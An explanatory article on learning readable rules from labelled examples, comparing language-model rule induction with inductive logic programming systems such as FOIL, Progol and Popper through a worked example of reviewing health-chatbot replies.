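# Learning Checkable Rules from Examples with Language Models and with Symbolic Rule Learners

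## The problem of learning a rule from labelled examples

Rule induction means inferring a general rule from particular examples. A learner receives a few cases labelled with the right answers and produces an explicit rule that gives an answer for every case, including new ones. The rule may be an English sentence, a piece of code or a logical formula. Most machine learning also generalises from examples, but a neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which produce predictions without giving a rule that a person could read.

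Two kinds of learner can do this job. The older is inductive logic programming (ILP), which learns rules in formal logic. An ILP system receives positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge (the facts and predicates it may build rules from), and it searches the space of rules they allow. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) dates the field from a 1991 paper by Muggleton, with forerunners that include Plotkin's 1971 work on when one logical clause is more general than another and Shapiro's 1983 work on inducing Prolog programs.

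The newer kind is the large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. It reads the examples in a prompt and writes a candidate rule in English or code, which a program or a person can then test. This line of work is only about four years old. *A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) lists seventeen benchmarks for it. One of them, *Instruction Induction* (Honovich and colleagues, 2022), tests whether models can describe a task in words after seeing a few examples of it.

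### Why write the rule down

Judging a chatbot's replies is a useful case because developers do it both with and without explicit rules. Without rules, they commonly collect pairs of replies, record which one a person preferred, and use these preferences to train a reward model, a network that scores any new reply but gives no reasons for the score. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a preference between two replies reduces every criterion to one comparison, while a rubric (a written list of criteria) shows which criteria a reply meets and which it violates.

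People can also object to a specific part of a rubric and get it changed, which nobody can do with a weight in a neural network. *WHBench* (2026), a test of chatbots on women's health, uses a rubric with 23 criteria in eight categories. A reply loses five points for failing a safety criterion and one for failing a formatting criterion, so that a tidy but dangerous answer cannot score well. A gynaecologist who thinks five points is too lenient can argue for a larger penalty.

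A language model can learn a rubric from examples, without experts to write it. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model learn criteria, which a person can read and edit, from only 70 preference pairs. A small model, Qwen3-8B, then judged replies by those criteria and scored 80.91% on the benchmark RewardBench2, against 78.20% for a reward model built on the same network and trained on 26 million pairs. This comparison somewhat overstates how much the rubric contributed, because most of the score comes from what Qwen3-8B could already do. Xie and colleagues credit the criteria with a gain of 6.54% over the same judge working without them.

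Scientists have long wanted readable rules. Cropper and Dumančić describe a 1992 study in which an ILP system compared drugs and produced rules about the flexibility and polarisability of the chemical groups at particular positions on a molecule. A chemist can check such a rule against known chemistry, independently of how well it fits the data.

Someone who wants only predictions may do better without a rule, though. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on small grid puzzles. The model got 33.1% of the output grids right when asked for them directly, but only 18.7% in the best setting where it had to write a rule first and a program carried the rule out. This result is for a 2023 model, and writing a rule first worked better on three other datasets.

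### Eight replies and three rules

Suppose a reviewer at a health service has read eight replies from its chatbot and marked each "reject" or "accept". Each reply has four recorded features: whether it gives a dose, whether it cites a source, whether a layperson or a clinician asked the question, and whether the reply is long or short. Three candidate rules are meant to reproduce the reviewer's decisions. Each rule specifies when to reject a reply, and every other reply is accepted.

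- Rule A: the reply gives a dose.
- Rule B: the reply gives a dose without a source.
- Rule C: as rule B, unless a clinician asked.

| Reply | Dose | Source | Asked by | Length | Reviewer | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | yes | no | layperson | long | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| e2 | yes | no | layperson | long | reject | reject | reject | reject |
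| e3 | yes | yes | layperson | long | accept | **reject** | accept | accept |
| e4 | yes | no | clinician | short | accept | **reject** | **reject** | accept |
| e5 | no | no | layperson | long | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| e6 | no | yes | layperson | short | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| e7 | yes | no | layperson | short | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| e8 | no | no | clinician | short | accept | accept | accept | accept |
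| Right | | | | | | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Bold type marks the mistakes. Rule A is a reasonable first guess because every rejected reply gives a dose, but it wrongly rejects e3, which has a source, and e4, which went to a clinician. Rule B fixes the mistake on e3, and rule C fixes the one on e4.

### The task stated formally

Qiu and colleagues give the version of the task that suits a language model. Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is an input (here a reply with its features) and y is the correct output (here "reject" or "accept"). The learner sees a set D of such pairs and returns a rule h. Now h is only a piece of text, and a piece of text does not label anything by itself. Something has to turn it into a function from inputs to outputs, and that something is the interpreter, I. Applying I to h gives the function I(h), and applying that function to an input gives a label, I(h)(x).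 The fit of the rule is the share of examples on which this label is the right one:

fit(h) = (number of pairs (x, y) in D for which I(h)(x) = y) ÷ (number of pairs in D)

Rules A, B and C have fits of 0.75, 0.875 and 1. Applying the same formula to examples the learner never saw measures how well a rule generalises.

The interpreter can be a program or a person. Qiu and colleagues used a grammar parser for one dataset. For another, a language model translated the English rule into a Python program, which a computer then ran. They note that different interpreters may apply the same rule differently. For example, if a reply says "take a couple of tablets", one reader may decide that it "gives a dose" while another wants milligrams, and the two will then report different fits for rule A. In the table above, somebody has already settled such cases. Qiu and colleagues also don't show the interpreter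 the original examples, so the rule itself must contain everything needed to apply it.

ILP poses the problem as a pair of conditions, with no score. One label becomes the concept to learn, in this case "reject". The replies that the reviewer rejected (e1, e2 and e7) are then the positive examples, E+, and the other five are the negative examples, E−. It may feel backwards to call a rejected reply positive, but the word means only that the concept applies to it. The background knowledge B lists facts such as gives_dose(e1) and cites_source(e3). ILP usually treats any fact missing from the list as false, so nobody has to record that e5 cites no source. In the most common form of the task, which Cropper and Dumančić call learning from entailment, the learner must return a hypothesis H, a set of one or more rules, such that:

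- for every e in E+, B ∪ H ⊨ e (H is complete);
- for every e in E−, B ∪ H ⊭ e (H is consistent).

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". A set of statements entails another statement if that statement must be true whenever all the statements in the set are true. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) still gives the same two conditions, in a shorthand that leaves out "for every".

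In logic-programming notation, rule A is written `reject(X) :- gives_dose(X)`, which means that X is a reject if X gives a dose. Together with the fact `gives_dose(e3)`, it entails `reject(e3)`. But e3 is a negative example, so rule A is inconsistent. It is still complete, because it also entails `reject(e1)`, `reject(e2)` and `reject(e7)`. Rule B is also complete, and only e4 makes it inconsistent. Only rule C is both complete and consistent.

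These two conditions can distinguish rules that have the same fit. The rule "reject a long reply that gives a dose without a source" gets 7 of 8 right, exactly like rule B, but its one mistake is failing to reject e7. It is consistent but incomplete, while rule B is complete but inconsistent. For a health service, accepting a bad reply about dosage is presumably worse than rejecting a good one. The two mistakes also need opposite repairs. *Hypothesis Frontier* (Batzoglou, 2026), which describes a system that combines a language model with symbolic search, therefore has the checker list false positives, which show that a formula needs restricting, separately from false negatives, which show that it needs widening. It also uses the strict standard, under which one misclassified object invalidates a formula. Many ILP systems relax this standard because real labels contain errors, and look for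 a hypothesis that entails as many positive and as few negative examples as possible.

"Coverage" can mean two things in this literature. Example coverage is the share of the positive examples that a rule accounts for. Rules A, B and C all have an example coverage of 3 out of 3, but the useless rule "reject everything" does too, so the figure means little without the negative examples. Problem coverage is the share of rule-learning problems that a method solves. Batzoglou, for example, reports that problem coverage, measured as the share of problems with an exactly fitting formula, rose from 4.7% to 29.0% on one benchmark.

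Accuracy can be much higher on single examples than on whole problems. In Qiu and colleagues' tests on a dataset of made-up commands, GPT-4 answered 61.7% of the items correctly when it answered them directly, but there was no problem on which it got every item right.

Others define coverage differently. In the ILP system Aleph, coverage is the number of positives entailed minus the number of negatives entailed, which gives 1, 2 and 3 for rules A, B and C. Chen and colleagues use "observation coverage" for what is called fit above. Xie and colleagues define a criterion's coverage as the share of test pairs on which it favours one of the two replies, rightly or wrongly.

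### Three questions behind one accuracy figure

Suppose that a language model labels the eight replies and gets only e4 wrong. It may have learned rule B and applied it correctly, or learned rule C and failed to apply its exception to e4. Both would produce the same eight labels, so we cannot tell from the labels whether the model needs a better rule or already has a good rule and needs a better interpreter.

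A rule with a perfect score may still not be the one the reviewer had in mind. "Reject a dose without a source, unless a clinician asked and the reply is short" also gets 8 of 8, because both replies to clinicians are short. It differs from rule C on a long reply to a clinician that gives a dose and no source, but the eight examples contain no such reply. So an accuracy figure does not separate three questions: whether the learner found a good rule, whether the interpreter applied it correctly, and whether it is the intended rule.

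The best evidence that the mixture misleads in practice comes from Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They gave three models 480 grid puzzles, each built around a simple idea such as "inside and outside", and asked for the rule in words along with the output grid. Then they sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that worked on the demonstrations in some other way, and those that did not work. Given the grids as text, OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the outputs right, slightly more than the 73% people got from pictures. But about 27% of o3's correct outputs came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

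The correct answer to one of these puzzles is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead wrote a rule that picks the second-smallest number among the rarest colour codes. The rule fitted every demonstration and happened to give the right answer on the test.

The human figure is less certain than it looks, because Beger and colleagues could not classify roughly 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers and had no human rules for the wrong answers. They also tested no models newer than those of 2025, so the proportions may well have changed since. Output accuracy alone would probably still not reveal them.

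Accuracy can also understate how often a model finds the intended rule. When the same puzzles were presented as images, o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of them but produced the right grid on only 29.2%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often had the rule but failed to apply it. Nor does a correct output guarantee correct execution. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) checked the working behind the sums of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, and found that at five digits only 24 of its 90 correct answers came from correctly executing the procedure.

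A learner can also succeed without a rule that anyone can state. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) built a text game in which a player must work out from earlier episodes which weapon defeats which guardian. One version of the hidden rule has the same form as rule C. The guardian's class determines the size of the weapon, except that one particular role always requires the same weapon, whatever the class. Zheng and colleagues scored each model separately on how well it described the rule and how efficiently it won.

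The two scores rose together, but the rank correlation was weaker for the six models (0.54) than for people (0.85, from only seven participants). Some models, most visibly Gemini-3.1-Flash, won fairly often but described the rule so badly that their descriptions scored near zero. Zheng and colleagues also varied how many of the demonstrations they showed to two other models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, which could describe the rules at least in part. In one task, their success rate tracked the odds of guessing correctly among the weapons already shown in the demonstrations, which doesn't require learning a rule.

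## Choosing the language the rule is written in

A developer can write rule C as a logic clause, a computer program, English limited to an agreed list of phrases, or unrestricted English. The choice largely determines who or what can act as the interpreter, and how much work someone must do before learning starts.

### Rule C in four languages

As a logic clause, rule C looks like this:

```
reject(X) :- gives_dose(X), not cites_source(X), not from_clinician(X).
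```

The commas mean "and". Reply e1 is a reject because the background knowledge contains gives_dose(e1) but neither cites_source(e1) nor from_clinician(e1). An engine for Prolog, the best-known logic-programming language, can run the clause and gives the same answer every time.

A Python version can work on the text of the reply itself:

```
def reject(reply):
    dose = re.search(r"\d+\s*(mg|ml|tablets?)", reply.text)
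    source = re.search(r"according to|guideline", reply.text)
    return bool(dose) and not source and reply.asked_by != "clinician"
```

The two searches use regular expressions, which are patterns of characters. The pattern for a dose finds "400 mg" and "2 tablets". It misses "take a couple of tablets", and it wrongly matches "drink a 200 ml glass of water".

In English with a fixed vocabulary, the rule might read: "If the reply gives a dose, and the reply cites no source, and a layperson asked, then reject the reply." A program can apply this rule by matching words, as long as the description of each reply uses exactly the same phrases.

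In free English, the reviewer could write: "Reject anything that tells ordinary members of the public how much medicine to take without backing it up." Most people would understand this at once but might disagree about whether "most doctors recommend 400 mg" counts as backing it up.

| Language | What someone must supply first | What it can express | Who can apply it | What typically goes wrong |
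|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic clauses | A list of predicates, and the facts about every reply | Conditions and relations built from those predicates | A Prolog engine | A fact is wrong or missing, or no predicate exists for the property that matters |
| Program code | The format of the input | Anything a program can compute from the text | A computer | A pattern misses a paraphrase or matches the wrong thing |
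| English with a fixed vocabulary | The agreed phrases, and a description of every reply in those phrases | Roughly what logic clauses can | A word-matching program, or a person | A small change of wording stops the rule from applying |
| Free English | Only the replies themselves | Any property that people can put into words | A language model or a person | Two readers apply the same rule differently |

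### Turning replies into facts

The eight replies came with their features already recorded, but ordinary text doesn't, and this is the main obstacle for symbolic learners. In *Learning Symbolic Rules for Reasoning in Quasi-Natural Language*, Yang and Deng (2021) point out that ILP on natural language would need a complete list of objects and predicates fixed in advance, as well as a flawless program for translating sentences into logic, and they consider both infeasible.

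A programmer can write at least a rough pattern for gives_dose. Suppose the reviewer also rejects condescending replies. An ordinary program can't compute that predicate, because a phrase like "as you probably know" can be rude in one reply and polite in another. If the facts don't include condescending(e1), an ILP system can't learn a rule about it. Some ILP systems can invent predicates, but they build them from the ones they already have.

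A language model can fill the gap by judging each reply and recording the answer as a fact. In *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024) had a model compute a small number of readable features from texts, which a rule learner could then use. These features predicted about as well as SciBERT embeddings, the long, unreadable lists of numbers that a neural network produces from a text. However, the facts then depend on the model's judgement. A clause containing condescending(X) looks as exact as any other, but a reader can't tell from it what the model counted as condescending.

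The model will also get some facts wrong. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on each predicate and its errors are independent. Rule C needs three facts about a reply, so the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

Whether a wrong fact changes the label depends on the reply. A reply that should be rejected meets all three of the rule's conditions, so any wrong fact lets it through, and the rule misses 27% of such replies. Replies e3, e4 and e5 each fail exactly one condition. The rule wrongly rejects one of them only if the model gets that fact wrong and the other two right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 8.1%. Replies e6 and e8 each fail two conditions, so each has a 0.9% chance of being wrongly rejected.

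Averaged over the eight replies, about 87% of the labels would be right, the same as for rule B with perfect facts. But three quarters of the expected mistakes are bad replies about dosage that reach laypeople. To catch 95% of those replies, the model would have to judge each predicate correctly about 98.3% of the time.

Independence is a convenient assumption but probably false. If the errors all fell on the same confusing replies, 90% of replies would have all three facts right. If no two errors fell on the same reply, 70% would. The service may also know from its login records who asked the question, which leaves only two facts to extract.

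Errors in the facts do even more harm during learning. If the same model supplied the facts for the eight training examples, rule C would fit all eight only about 30% of the time. The rest of the time, a learner that accepts only complete and consistent rules would reject rule C, even though it is the right rule.

Recent models can do much better than 90% on clear, factual text. In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026), the model Qwen-plus extracted 224 facts from an excerpt of engineering text with an F1 score of 0.993. (F1 averages precision, the share of extracted items that are right, and recall, the share of right items that were extracted.) A hand-written extractor did equally well on the text it was written for, but its score fell to 0.126 when the layout changed. It failed by returning nothing, which is easy to notice, whereas the models'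 mistakes were plausible values.

If an input value is wrong but plausible, a logic program computes with it anyway. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) gives examples from Granite-4.1 8B, a small model that extracted facts for a solver. The model recorded a flight from Wuhan to Portland as domestic, so the solver computed a fee of $2,249 instead of $2,314. In a tax case, the model copied $29,314 as $29,114, and the final result was off by $1,956.

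Larger models make such mistakes too. *DeonticBench* (2026) sorted the errors that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 made when translating hard legal cases into Prolog. In one group of tasks, the models especially often got facts wrong, such as the filing status. In housing and immigration cases, they more often picked the wrong legal rule, which better fact extraction would not fix.

Two systems offer partial remedies. *FF-NSL* (2021) attaches the neural network's confidence to each fact so that the symbolic learner can give doubtful facts less weight. *World2Rules* (2026), which learns safety rules from aviation data, checks the extracted facts for consistency before learning and afterwards deletes any rule with less than a fifth of the support of the best-supported one. The consistency check can catch contradictions, but it would miss a wrong fact that fits with all the others. Missing and superfluous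 facts were the main type of error in *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025), where models extracted facts from images, and they badly damaged the resulting rules.

### Code that reads the text directly

Program code doesn't need the separate list of facts, because the rule can check the text directly. This works well for properties that show in the form of the words and badly for properties that depend on meaning. Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) measured the difference in *RuleChef*. They gave a language model, Kimi-K2.6, labelled passages from judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and had it write regular expressions that find personal information. Types of information such as dates and case numbers have a regular format, but types such as people, organisations and places don't.

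When the model wrote its rules in a single attempt, the F1 score was 74.2 on the types with a regular format and 7.4 on the others. Kovács and colleagues then let the model revise its rules over several rounds, accepting a revision only if it held up on a holdout set. This raised the scores to 83.5 and 44.4. The figures come from single runs, which can vary by about three points, but the gap between the two groups of types is much larger than that.

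Rules in code also tend to leave many cases undecided. On 200 questions from bank customers, the learned rules had a precision of 97.6% but a recall of only 61.0%. The same language model, answering without rules, reached 98.0% on both. But the rules run without a model, and the bank's staff can repair them. Kovács and colleagues noticed that their rule for quantities was matching case numbers such as 1432/03. After they told the model this in one sentence of feedback, the F1 score for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6.

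Code written by a model can express more than simple patterns can. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026), a small model wrote programs for extracting information from text that were highly competitive with programs a developer had written with the help of a frontier model. But a program can still only test what someone knows how to compute, so it can't test whether a text is condescending unless it calls a language model.

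### English treated as symbols

Yang and Deng tried to combine the exactness of logic with ordinary sentences. In their language, MetaQNL, a sentence is a sequence of words and variables, and a rule derives one sentence from others. Rule C would become:

[X] gives a dose ; [X] cites no source ; a layperson asked [X] ⊢ reject [X]

The sign ⊢ separates the premises from the conclusion, and [X] can stand for any sequence of words. If the sentences "e1 gives a dose", "e1 cites no source" and "a layperson asked e1" are all among the assumptions, the prover derives "reject e1". It only checks whether the words are the same and doesn't use their meaning.

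Their learning algorithm starts from concrete rules, which have no variables. One of these might be "e1 gives a dose; e1 cites no source; a layperson asked e1 ⊢ reject e1". The algorithm then compares pairs of rules and finds the most specific rule that covers both, a step called anti-unification. The corresponding rule for e7 differs from this one only in the name of the reply, so the algorithm replaces the name with a variable and arrives at rule C. Finally, a solver chooses the set of rules M that makes this quantity as small as possible:

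L(M) = |M| − λ⁺N⁺ − λ⁻N⁻

Here |M| is the number of rules, N⁺ is the number of positive examples that the rules prove, and N⁻ is the number of negative examples that they correctly fail to prove. The weights λ⁺ and λ⁻ set how much each positive and negative example counts. Without the term |M|, memorising each example with its own rule would score as well as finding a general rule. With both weights at 1.28, a setting that Yang and Deng used, rule C scores 1 − 1.28 × 3 − 1.28 × 5 = −9.24. Three separate rules for e1, e2 and e7 also label everything correctly, but their score is worse, at −7.24. Rule B gets one negative example wrong and scores −7.96.

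The method did very well on artificial text. In one test, SCAN, the task is to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. After training on the 400 shortest of about 17,000 examples, the system got every test item right and recovered the rules used to generate the dataset. On RuleTaker, a set of logic problems in synthetic English, it reached 99.4% accuracy with 79 rules, compared with 99.6% for a neural network with 11 billion parameters.

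Yang and Deng gave the system considerable help on both SCAN and RuleTaker. For SCAN, they allowed only candidate rules in which the meaning of a long command depends on its parts. For RuleTaker, they took the concrete rules from correct proofs that came with the dataset and left the system to generalise them.

Their one test on real language used single words rather than sentences. The system had to work out each word's dictionary form and grammatical tags in Spanish, Swahili and Turkish. On past and future tenses, which were rare in the training data, it beat a standard neural network in Swahili (an F1 score of 81 against 75) but lost in Spanish (55 against 66) and Turkish (53 against 69).

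The weakness is that rules must match the text exactly. Yang and Deng note that a rule beginning "The [A] likes cats" doesn't apply to "An elephant likes cats". They added approximate matching, which brought Spanish up to 66 but left Turkish at 53. Approximate matching would do little for a health chatbot, because "Take 400 mg every six hours" has no words in common with "gives a dose". Someone would still have to restate each reply in the agreed phrases, which is the same job as extracting facts.

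### Free English and its readers

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Inductive Reasoners*, argued for learning English rules from English facts instead of using formal language. They objected that symbolic learners can't take in raw text, can fail because of a few wrong labels, and treat "be able to" and "be capable of" as unrelated symbols. The objection about raw text is the strongest. Many ILP systems tolerate some wrong labels, and an agreed vocabulary gets rid of synonyms, but someone must first translate the text into that vocabulary.

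To test the idea, Yang and colleagues built DEER, a dataset of 1,200 pairs of rules and facts about subjects such as zoology, history and physics. The first author wrote each rule and collected web passages that support it. For example, three passages about the Venus flytrap, pitcher plants and sundews support the rule "If a plant is carnivorous, then it probably has a trapping structure."

Free English allows the word "probably", which keeps the rule from overstating its certainty as a strict clause would, but also means that a carnivorous plant without a trap no longer refutes it. DEER also has no labelled cases on which to run a rule, so Yang and colleagues scored each rule by how closely its wording resembled the human one, and had people judge its quality.

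Those human judges rated 45% of the rules from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, as good. Yang and colleagues then trained four filters to remove rules that contradicted the facts, clashed with reality, failed to generalise or were trivial. Of the rules that passed, 70% were good, but the filters also removed nearly half of the good rules. GPT-J is very weak by current standards, so these figures are little evidence of what a model can do today.

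A better test of an English rule is whether following it gives the right outputs. In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) tested instructions that InstructGPT and people had written from five examples of a task. They gave a model only the instruction and new inputs, and measured how often the outputs were right, which they called execution accuracy. Over 24 tasks, such as forming plurals and judging the sentiment of film reviews, InstructGPT's instructions scored 43.6 and people's scored 66.4.

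InstructGPT also carried out the instructions, including those that people had written, and how it interpreted them raised some scores and lowered others. For the task of giving a word's opposite, 60% of the instructions it wrote were "Reverse the input". The model carried this out by reversing the letters, though a person might take it to mean reversing the meaning. Given "Add 's' to the end of each word", an inaccurate rule for plurals, it still turned "life" into "lives". In the task of putting sentences into the passive, the phrase "The friend wrote the following output:" often led the model to do so, even though it contains no instruction.

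Interpretation is the obstacle for rules written in English, as fact extraction is for rules written in logic. A model or a person must interpret the words to apply the rule, so the score depends on both the rule and its reader. Models have improved greatly since 2022, but small ones can still misread a task. In *STRATEGY-INDUCT* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), where models wrote instructions from three sample questions without answers, several small models sorted objects into categories when the task was to count them.

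In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) learned English rules from labelled documents, each several pages long. The tasks were to decide whether a contract supports a statement, whether a conference accepted a paper, and whether a hospital patient would be readmitted. Each rule has a trigger and a list of exceptions, much like rule C. One rule predicts readmission when a cancer patient goes home while the disease is "still unstable or under intensive treatment", unless the patient is stable, has started no cancer treatment and has no new complications. A program that determines from a discharge summary whether a disease is "unstable" would be hard to write.

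The method starts with no rules and works through the training examples in batches. When a rule assigns the wrong label to a document, one model proposes an exception and another rewrites the rule. For example, a mistake on e4 would lead the models to rewrite rule B as rule C. When no rule applies and the default label is wrong, the models write a new rule. The method then keeps the small set of rules that does best on separate validation data.

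Zhou and colleagues report the results as macro-F1, which averages the F1 score over the possible labels so that a rare label counts as much as a common one:

| System | Contracts | Papers | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini without rules | 0.743 | 0.789 | 0.517 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with learned rules | 0.790 | 0.795 | 0.597 |
| Qwen3-4B without rules | 0.668 | 0.707 | 0.517 |
| Qwen3-4B with learned rules | 0.640 | 0.681 | 0.561 |
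| Network trained on labels only | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.630 |
| Qwen3-4B after further training | 0.851 | 0.825 | 0.652 |

The rules helped GPT-4.1-mini on all three tasks, though barely on the papers. They helped the much smaller Qwen3-4B only on readmission and made it worse on the other two. The model that applies the rules also influences which rules the method learns, so this comparison can't show whether Qwen3-4B got worse rules or misapplied good ones.

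GPT-4.1-mini with its readable rulebook also performed worse on every task than a network that was trained only on the labels and gives no rules. But the network learned from all the training data, while the rulebook came from a small part of it.

The last row has the best results overall. To get them, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini reason through the training documents with the rulebook in its prompt, trained Qwen3-4B to imitate that reasoning, and then improved Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning. The finished model labels documents without the rulebook in its prompt. If a doctor corrected the rule about cancer patients, the model's predictions would stay the same until someone retrained it.

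## Finding the rule with a symbolic learner

Once someone has chosen the predicates and recorded the facts, a symbolic learner searches the many rules that can be built from those predicates for one that is complete and consistent. A person could try every combination for the eight replies by hand. Larger problems have millions of candidate rules or far more, so much ILP research is about finding a good rule without testing most of the others.

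Suppose the learner may use four predicates: gives_dose, no_source, layperson and long. Rule C then becomes:

```
reject(X) :- gives_dose(X), no_source(X), layperson(X).
```

The predicates no_source and layperson replace "not cites_source" and "not from_clinician", because many ILP systems can't learn rules that contain "not". On its own, each predicate covers these replies:

| Condition | Rejected replies covered | Accepted replies covered |
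|---|---|---|
| gives_dose | e1, e2, e7 | e3, e4 |
| no_source | e1, e2, e7 | e4, e5, e8 |
| layperson | e1, e2, e7 | e3, e5, e6 |
| long | e1, e2 | e3, e5 |

### The order from general to specific

One rule is more general than another if it covers everything the other covers. Adding a condition makes a rule more specific, so the most general rule has no conditions and rejects every reply. The most specific rule has all four conditions and rejects only e1 and e2.

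Rules about relations need a more careful definition, because they can use different variables for the same thing. Most ILP systems use one that Plotkin worked out in 1971, called theta-subsumption. It treats a rule as a set made up of its head and its conditions. Rule C₁ subsumes rule C₂ if some substitution θ for the variables of C₁ turns it into a subset of C₂:

C₁θ ⊆ C₂

For example, the first of these rules subsumes the second:

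```
reject(X) :- cites(X, S).
reject(A) :- cites(A, B), withdrawn(B).
```

Replacing X with A and S with B turns the first rule into part of the second. The first rule rejects any reply that cites something, so it also rejects every reply that cites a withdrawn source.

A learner could compare what two rules entail instead, but Cropper and Dumančić point out that entailment between clauses is undecidable, which means that no program can decide every case. Subsumption is decidable, though checking it can take a long time. A rule that subsumes another also entails it, but the reverse doesn't always hold, so a learner that relies on subsumption misses some entailments but never infers a false one.

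The ordering is useful because when one rule fails a test, many other rules also fail it. If a rule covers an accepted reply, so does every more general rule. If a rule misses a rejected reply, so does every more specific rule.

### Building one rule at a time

Ross Quinlan's FOIL (1990), one of the best-known early systems, starts with the most general rule and adds one condition at a time. It extends his earlier decision-tree learner, ID3, from tables to relations. At each step, FOIL adds the condition with the highest information gain:

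gain = p × [log₂(p ÷ (p + n)) − log₂(p₀ ÷ (p₀ + n₀))]

Here p₀ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples that the rule covers before the addition, and p and n are the numbers afterwards. Conditions that introduce new variables need a slightly more complicated count. The part in brackets measures how much purer the covered set becomes, and multiplying by p favours conditions that keep many positive examples.

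The rule without conditions covers all eight replies, so p₀ is 3 and n₀ is 5. Adding gives_dose leaves 3 positives and 2 negatives, for a gain of 2.03. The gain is 1.25 for no_source and for layperson, and 0.83 for long, so FOIL adds gives_dose. In the next round, no_source and layperson tie at 0.97, and long has a gain of 0.30. FOIL adds no_source and layperson one after the other, in either order, and arrives at rule C after scoring nine candidates in total.

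If a rule doesn't cover every positive example, FOIL sets aside the ones it covers and builds another rule for the rest. This method, called set covering, goes back to Michalski's AQ algorithm of 1969.

The search is fast because it is greedy, but it can miss rules whose conditions are informative only in combination. Suppose a reviewer rejected replies with either a dose or a source but not both, and all four combinations of dose and source, present or absent, were equally common. The reviewer would reject half of all replies and also half of those with a dose, so the gain for gives_dose would be zero. The same would be true of any other single condition on doses or sources, so FOIL would have no basis for choosing its first condition.

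Other systems start from the examples and generalise. Golem (Muggleton and Feng, 1990), used in the 1992 drug study, takes two examples and finds the most specific rule that covers both (their least general generalisation), much as MetaQNL does. Reply e1 satisfies all four predicates and e7 satisfies all but *long*, so their least general generalisation is rule C. The choice of pair matters because generalising from e1 and e2 would keep the condition *long*, and the resulting rule would miss e7.

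Muggleton's Progol (1995) combines both directions. It picks one positive example, writes down the most specific rule that covers it (the bottom clause), and then searches only generalisations of that rule. If it started from e7, it would never consider the condition long, so it would have seven combinations of conditions to search instead of the full fifteen it would have from e1.

### Popper: learning from failed candidates

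Many recent ILP systems use a general-purpose solver to search for rules. One is Popper, which Cropper and Morel (2020) introduced in *Learning programs by learning from failures*. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that science advances by refuting hypotheses. The system repeats three steps until it finds a rule or runs out of candidates.

1. **Generate.** Popper asks a solver for a candidate that satisfies all the constraints so far. The solver uses answer set programming (ASP), in which a programmer describes what a valid solution must look like and the solver finds solutions that match. Here each solution represents a program, meaning a set of one or more rules. Popper asks for the smallest programs first.
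2. **Test.** Popper translates the solution into Prolog and runs it on every example.
3. **Constrain.** If the program fails, Popper adds constraints that exclude it and many related programs, and goes back to the first step.

ASP solvers are good at finding combinations that satisfy many constraints, but most must first write out every instance of a rule for every object. This is impossible when there are infinitely many numbers or lists, a case Prolog handles easily.

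With one rule allowed, the search on the eight replies goes as follows. The solver may propose candidates of the same size in a different order.

| Test | Conditions | Mistakes | What Popper excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gives_dose | covers e3, e4 | everything more general |
| 2 | no_source | covers e4, e5, e8 | everything more general |
| 3 | layperson | covers e3, e5, e6 | everything more general |
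| 4 | long | covers e3, e5 and misses e7 | everything more general or more specific |
| 5 | gives_dose, no_source | covers e4 | everything more general |
| 6 | gives_dose, layperson | covers e3 | everything more general |
| 7 | no_source, layperson | covers e5 | everything more general |
| 8 | gives_dose, no_source, layperson | none | (Popper returns this rule) |

Test 4 saves the most work. The condition long misses e7, and no further condition can bring e7 back. In the notation of Popper's current version, the constraint is:

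```
:- hlit(R, reject, (0,)), blit(R, long, (0,)).
```

A clause with nothing to the left of `:-` forbids whatever follows it. This one forbids any rule R that has reject in its head and long among its conditions, where 0 stands for the first variable. The clause excludes seven other combinations, including "gives_dose, no_source, long", which is too specific because it also misses e7. A search that excluded only the candidates it had already tested would need 11 to 14 tests to find rule C, compared with 8 here.

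The constraints on more general programs are useful mainly when a program can have more than one rule, since Popper has already tested every rule with fewer conditions. Adding a second rule to a program also makes it more general. If Popper may use two rules, test 1 excludes every program that contains `reject(X) :- gives_dose(X)` alongside another rule, because no added rule can undo the wrong rejection of e3.

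Popper can exclude still more when a candidate covers no positive example. In a program whose rules don't depend on one another, such a candidate contributes nothing, so the smallest correct program can't contain it or any more specific version of it.

*Learning Higher-Order Programs without Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2021) describes this approach as based on counterexample-guided synthesis, in which the tests that one program fails guide the choice of the next. Cropper and Morel distinguish Popper from ILASP3, an earlier system with a similar loop. ILASP3 turns an example that its program doesn't cover into a constraint, which requires listing every possible rule in advance. Popper turns the failed program itself into a constraint and doesn't need that list.

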